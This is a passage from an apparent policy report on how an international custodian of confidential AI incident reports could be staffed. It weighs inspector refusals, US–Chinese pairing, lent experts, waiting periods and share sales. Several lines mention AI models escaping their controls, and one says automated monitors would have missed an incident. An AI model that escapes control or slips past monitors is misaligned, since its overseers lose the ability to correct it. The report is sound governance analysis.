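Some of the experts a custodian would want have already resigned. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) describes a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left the industry, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. A month later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough.

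Nobody seems to have published a count of how many have left for this reason. A custodian would also have to compete for them with employers such as Bengio's own non-profit, LawZero, which is recruiting with more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. The knowledge that makes former staff valuable also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left in the spring of 2026 would not have worked on the models the companies released that autumn.

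AI companies might not accept experts as neutral. Yoshua Bengio, for example, holds many of the posts that a neutral expert might hold. He leads the *International AI Safety Report* and is one of the two chairs of the UN panel, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. But he said in September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks yet offer no convincing technical solutions. He also runs an organisation that builds AI and receives money from two governments.

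A company could fairly worry that such a person would treat every report as proof of what he already believed. Under a voluntary scheme, it would not need a right of refusal because it could stop reporting. Critics may also dislike the custodian's secrecy. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) describes an October 2026 open letter whose signatories want AI breaches made public, and some of them might find it hard to keep quiet about a serious one.

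Excluding everyone who has criticised the industry would leave mostly people who work in it or hope to. Unlike a shareholder, someone who criticises all the companies equally has no obvious reason to favour one over another. Alarm about AI is not a sign of hostility to the companies either, since by Bengio's account the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Security Council speeches very similar to his.

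A fairer test would be whether a candidate had already taken a public position on the incident in question or on the honesty of the people who reported it. Bengio's general warnings about AI would not disqualify him under this test. His remark that the chief executives' actions "are not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice" might, because a custodian would often have to decide whether to believe those executives.

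## Ways to staff an AI custodian and what each would cost in neutrality

Even with enough fair-minded experts, a custodian would have to decide who employs them, who may object to them and which files each may read. Published proposals for international AI bodies address some of these questions, but most describe inspectors who would enforce limits on AI development, and a body that mainly keeps secrets about incidents has different needs.

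### What the published proposals provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. In their draft treaty, the United States and China lead a coalition of states through an Executive Council, and a technical body coordinates the checks. A company could not begin a training run above a fairly low threshold (about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips) until inspectors representing both powers had approved it in writing. The two powers would also supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. The plan extends paired inspection to the whole coalition, so a French developer would need approval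 from inspectors representing the United States and China, but not from one representing France.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the suspected state and the state requesting a challenge inspection would have to approve the team. The draft models the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which instead keeps both states' nationals off the team and makes states object to inspectors in advance. The draft has the technical body maintain lists of approved inspectors but sets no limit on refusals. If China approved nobody, the United States could complain to the Executive Council, where China would have a veto.

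The draft protects the technical body's Director-General from dismissal better than the OPCW protected José Bustani. The Council could recall the Director-General only by consensus, so neither power could force a dismissal while the other objected. But Council members would fund the regular budget, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft's articles on inspectors do not require a balance of nationalities or restrict the jobs that inspectors take afterwards.

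The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A custodian could not copy this rule, because an American company that reported a fault would in effect be reporting it to the Chinese government. The rule would have some advantage, since neither country would need a spy on the staff.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to staff messages, code and records of computer use. The article accepts that this would expose trade secrets but argues that states can steal them anyway. That may be true of a training method that employees discuss on the company's chat system, but it is less convincing for an incident report, which explains in one document how a model escaped its controls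 and which defences failed. The article does not address who would pay the inspectors, where they could work afterwards or whether a state could refuse an individual inspector.

Both plans follow the usual practice between two rivals. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined who does the checking under 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties used their own inspectors in 58 of 61 arrangements. When more states took part, nearly half the arrangements relied on a treaty body or another outside organisation. Such organisations also handled nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections. These figures show what governments agreed to but not how well it worked, and 13 is a small number of cases.

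Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, used the same database and concluded that a treaty on AI among many states would need a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. They warn that the OPCW's seven-year limit on service has led to a loss of expertise, but leave the staffing of the new body to later work. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested a global body that might include China and could resemble the IAEA, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). A body modelled on either organisation would probably let states refuse inspectors.

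Governments could instead build on the AI safety institutes that several of them already run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in five stages, from the institutes' own tests of new models to trial inspections of data centres. Using the institutes' staff would ease the shortage of experts, but those experts would be on national payrolls. Even friendly governments may not want to share much through the institutes. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) concludes that the institutes' international network, as it then stood, was not the best place for detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. A leak could reveal the companies' weak points and make their models easier to steal. China was not among the network's founding members, so a custodian that included China would have to overcome much more distrust.

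Two proposals come closer to a custodian's work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated organisation for sharing AI security incidents, like the centres through which American banks warn one another of attacks. The organisation could remove identifying details from reports, combine the reports and control who sees the remaining information. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) would avoid state vetoes by having many independent contributors watch public sources for signs that humans have lost control of an AI system. States cannot refuse contributors who read only public material, but these contributors would not see companies' confidential reports.

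Company funding is a further problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies control the terms on which outsiders examine them, including what the outsiders can test and publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, and tensions over publishing the findings soon followed. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays from who evaluates. That would be hard for a custodian that relied on yearly donations from five companies, because its largest donor could leave after one unwelcome finding. A levy that participants fixed for several years at a time would be safer.

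### Four designs

None of these proposals settles who would be on the staff, who would pay them and what would happen when they left. The table fills in those details for one illustrative version of each approach. A real custodian could combine several approaches.

| | Career staff | American and Chinese pairs | Staff open to refusal | Roster of lent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it hires | Promising engineers from any country, whom it trains for about two years | Equal numbers of Americans and Chinese, with each side choosing its own | Specialists from any country, whom each participant may refuse | Specialists whom governments or companies lend for one case |
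| Who pays | All participants, through a fixed levy | Each side pays its own team | All participants, through a fixed levy | The lender pays salaries, the custodian pays expenses |
| What they may see | Every file that a case requires | The same files as their counterparts | Only the files of participants that have accepted them | Only the case they came to work on |
| How they leave | At retirement, or earlier with a paid waiting period | They return to their own government or company | At the end of a fixed term, with a paid waiting period | They return to the lender within weeks |
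| Likeliest failure | They fall behind the companies' newest methods | They disagree, or one side passes on the other's secrets | Too few of them can compare reports | Lenders learn rivals' secrets, or keep their experts at home in a crisis |

A career staff would compromise neutrality the least, because its members would not depend on a participant for their next job. It would be weaker on expertise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so a trainee could spend two years learning about models that nobody uses any more. The custodian could send staff to work at AI companies for a few months each year, but the companies would then decide what the staff saw and could offer them jobs.

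Governments might also ask a career service to balance the nationalities of its staff, which slows hiring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites reporting that slow procedures and pressure to represent the member states delayed hiring at the EU AI Office, even for leadership posts. The location of the staff also matters, because the host may influence them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists this risk among the drawbacks of a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits.

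Pairing investigators from the two powers would give each power the most direct assurance. A Chinese developer that would never believe an American finding might believe one that a Chinese investigator had signed. But ABACC's pairs mostly measure nuclear material, while a custodian's pairs would have to interpret a model's behaviour. If the American investigator thought a model had knowingly attacked a real company and her Chinese colleague thought it had misunderstood a test, no measurement could settle the disagreement, and the custodian might have to issue two accounts, as the commission in Korea did. Letting either investigator send a warning alone would avoid deadlock, but it would also let one side raise false alarms about the other's products. A developer from a third country would have to show its secrets to two foreign powers with nobody from its own country on the team.

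A roster of experts lent by AI developers would have the most up-to-date people and could start work soonest. UNMOVIC's roster is only a partial precedent, because its experts became UN staff for the length of an inspection, whereas a lent expert stays on her employer's payroll. Experts would also be hardest to borrow when the custodian most needed them. If a fault in a shared tool hit several developers in the same week, each would want to keep its best people. A company that still agreed to lend someone might be the one most eager to learn what had happened to its rivals.

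Participants would probably be most willing to accept a staff whose members they could refuse, since each could keep out anyone it feared. The resulting loss of neutrality is easy to underestimate, because each participant sees only the effect of its own refusals.

### If each rival refuses the other's nationals

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people in the world are qualified to investigate incidents for the custodian: 110 Americans, 60 Chinese and 30 people from other countries. The next table shows how many of them could read each side's reports if one or both governments refused all investigators from the other country.

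| Refusals | Can read American reports | Can read Chinese reports | Can read both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Only China refuses Americans | 200 | 90 | 90 |
| Only the United States refuses Chinese nationals | 140 | 200 | 140 |
| Both refuse | 140 | 90 | 30 |

If both countries refuse staff, 140 people can still read the United States' reports and 90 can read China's, so neither government would see a shortage if it looked only at its own number. But only 30 people, or 15 per cent of the total, can read both countries' reports. If China has already refused the Americans, a retaliatory American refusal cuts that number from 90 to 30.

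If one in five of the 30 took the job, the custodian would have six people, half of the dozen specialists it would need to investigate a serious incident. A shortage of rare skills would be a bigger problem. If ten of the 200 are interpretability researchers, and specialty is unrelated to nationality, the chance that at least two of them are among the 30 is about 46 per cent, even before anyone turns the job down. A company that also refused its rivals' former employees would shrink the group again.

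Refusals on this scale would hurt a custodian more than they hurt the IAEA. An inspector whom Iran refuses can still work in Japan, and she doesn't need information from Iran to complete her findings there. A custodian has to work out whether an American company and a Chinese one have encountered the same fault, so someone has to know what is in both reports. With five participants, there are ten pairs whose reports might need comparing, and a refusal by one participant shuts a staff member out of four of them. With only two participants, a refusal by either one shuts her out of the only comparison.

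The IAEA compares states' records, for example by matching one country's exports of nuclear material with another's imports. Its staff can do this in Vienna, where a state's right to refuse inspectors gives it no say over who reads its file. Most of a custodian's work would be reading files, so a right to refuse readers would go well beyond what states have at the IAEA.

A custodian could therefore let participants refuse particular staff only for visits and for work on a company's own computers, and choose for itself who reads the reports. This would be the simplest remedy, but it would work only if participants could not stop reporting in response.

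### Reducing how many people see both files

The custodian could divide the work so that few people needed access to both sides' reports. In the invented example, it could draw on 140 people for a team handling American reports and on 90 for a team handling Chinese ones. Each team would investigate the incidents in its reports and write a technical description of each in a standard form. A third group of perhaps four people, all from the 30, would compare the descriptions. The six people willing to serve would be enough for this third group, though not for a full team of a dozen.

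The people comparing reports would then depend on what the two teams told them, and a team full of one side's nationals might leave out something embarrassing. To check for this, they could read a random sample of the original files. If a team had distorted three reports and they read a third of the files, they would have about a 70 per cent chance of opening the file behind at least one of them (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70), though they would still have to notice the distortion.

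The IAEA and the OPCW offer good precedents for dividing work in how they test samples. But the method may not work as well for incidents, because a swab contains the same particles whoever handles it, while an incident report loses detail each time someone summarises it.

Software could do some of the comparing. According to Lawfare, people can remember what they see, but programmers can write code that retains only what a task requires, and both sides can inspect the code before it runs. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how organisations can each inspect code, then run it on one another's private data. This is evidence that the approach can work, but it comes from parties that were already willing to work together.

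*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version for rivals, in which both sides would monitor a data centre in a neutral country. If software could not settle a question there, human assessors could examine any data the owner agreed to show them. They would send out only a yes or a no for each judgement, so the other side would learn only whether the owner had complied. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

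A yes-or-no answer is enough when the question is whether a state has kept a rule, but a custodian that issues a warning also has to tell people what to check. The custodian could still use such a centre for a preliminary question, such as whether two reports seem to describe the same fault, and give staff access to both reports only when the answer was yes. If one comparison in 20 produced a match, staff would open 95 per cent fewer pairs of files. But the software might miss matches, as Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

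Outside experts could help without seeing any file. The custodian might ask an interpretability researcher what could make a model ignore evidence that a target is real, leaving out the model, the company and the date. The field is so small, though, that she might work out from the question alone which company had a problem. The custodian could hide each real question among four invented ones, but this would take five times as much of the experts' time. The OPCW does something similar when it sends laboratories blank and control samples along with real ones. But inventing a convincing AI incident is harder than preparing a convincing blank sample, so this use of decoys is speculative.

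A company's employees already know its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests letting employees confidentially view some of their employer's claims so that they can report false ones. A custodian could likewise show them the company's incident reports, and nobody new would learn anything sensitive. An engineer who had worked on a failed test would notice an omission that an outsider would miss. This would work best where employees can safely contradict their employer, which a researcher is unlikely to try if the company holds her passport.

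### Limiting refusals

A cap on refusals would preserve most of the pool. If the United States and China could each refuse only 20 of the other's nationals, 160 of the 200 candidates could still read both sides' reports, compared with 30 if refusals had no limit. But a simple cap would let each government choose the 20 it feared most. Suppose six of the ten interpretability researchers are American, three are Chinese and one comes from elsewhere. China could refuse all six Americans and the United States all three Chinese, using only nine of their 40 refusals and leaving one researcher who could read both sides' reports. Iran did much the same when it removed a few of the IAEA's core experts in 2023.

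The custodian would therefore need a separate limit on refusals for each speciality. If neither government could refuse more than two of the ten interpretability researchers, at least six would remain. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule against excessive refusals and the American limit on dismissing jurors support the idea of limiting refusals, but a limit for each speciality goes further than either, so we can only guess at its effect. Participants might also argue about who counts as an interpretability researcher, and a government could try to get round the limit by defining the speciality narrowly.

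Participants could also be required to explain to a small panel, in confidence, why they refused a staff member. The best precedent may be the UN Ombudsperson who reviews requests from people seeking removal from the Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. Some governments have agreed to show the Ombudsperson classified information. A recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously overrules it or one of its members refers the case to the Council. So governments will sometimes explain a secret suspicion to an independent reviewer and accept a procedure in which no single committee member can simply block the result.

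Unlike a sanctions case, which concerns someone outside the organisation, a refusal concerns someone who may be about to read the government's own secrets. If China believed that a staff member worked for American intelligence, it would hardly tell a panel that included an American how it knew. The panel could instead consist of three people from countries that neither side distrusted, and perhaps only one of them would need to see the evidence. It could then tell the custodian whether the objection was to the person or only to her nationality. The panel might discourage the weakest refusals, but a government that refused to cooperate with it could still leave.

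### Waiting periods and shares

Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors who see sensitive material might have to agree not to work for any state or leading AI company for some years afterward, to keep them from taking rivals' secrets to their next job. They also mention making assessors live and work in isolation for years, but consider this unworkable in most cases.

A ban of this kind would be expensive, because the custodian would probably have to pay people not to work in their own field. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it pays a dozen specialists $400,000 a year each on three-year contracts, so four leave each year. If each then waits two years on full pay, the custodian is always paying eight former employees, which adds $3.2 million a year to a payroll of $4.8 million. Short contracts keep expertise fresh, but they make the ban much more expensive because more people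 leave each year. With seven-year contracts, the same wait adds only about $1.4 million.

Harack and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of letting assessors see the most sensitive material early in their service and giving them less sensitive work later. Someone on a three-year contract who read secret files only in her first year would leave two years after last seeing them. But the custodian would get only a third as much secret work from each specialist, so it would have to hire more of them, and they are the hardest staff to find.

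Waiting periods have precedents, since the EU and Britain already restrict the jobs that some officials take after leaving. Both can rely on their own laws and courts, but a custodian might only be able to stop paying someone who broke her promise to wait, which would matter little to a person with an offer worth millions. The custodian also could not stop a government from questioning one of its nationals when she came home. Waiting periods would therefore probably protect companies from one another better than they would protect the two powers from each other.

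The custodian could require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, as Ian Hogarth agreed to do, and check the sales against the companies' records. American law lets many federal officials postpone capital gains tax when ethics rules force them to sell, and participants could give the custodian's staff similar relief. A blind trust would not help at first, because staff would know which shares they had put in it.

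Selling shares in a former employer does not remove a researcher's loyalty to former colleagues or hope of going back. A sale is also not always possible, because if the company is private, the researcher may find no buyer.
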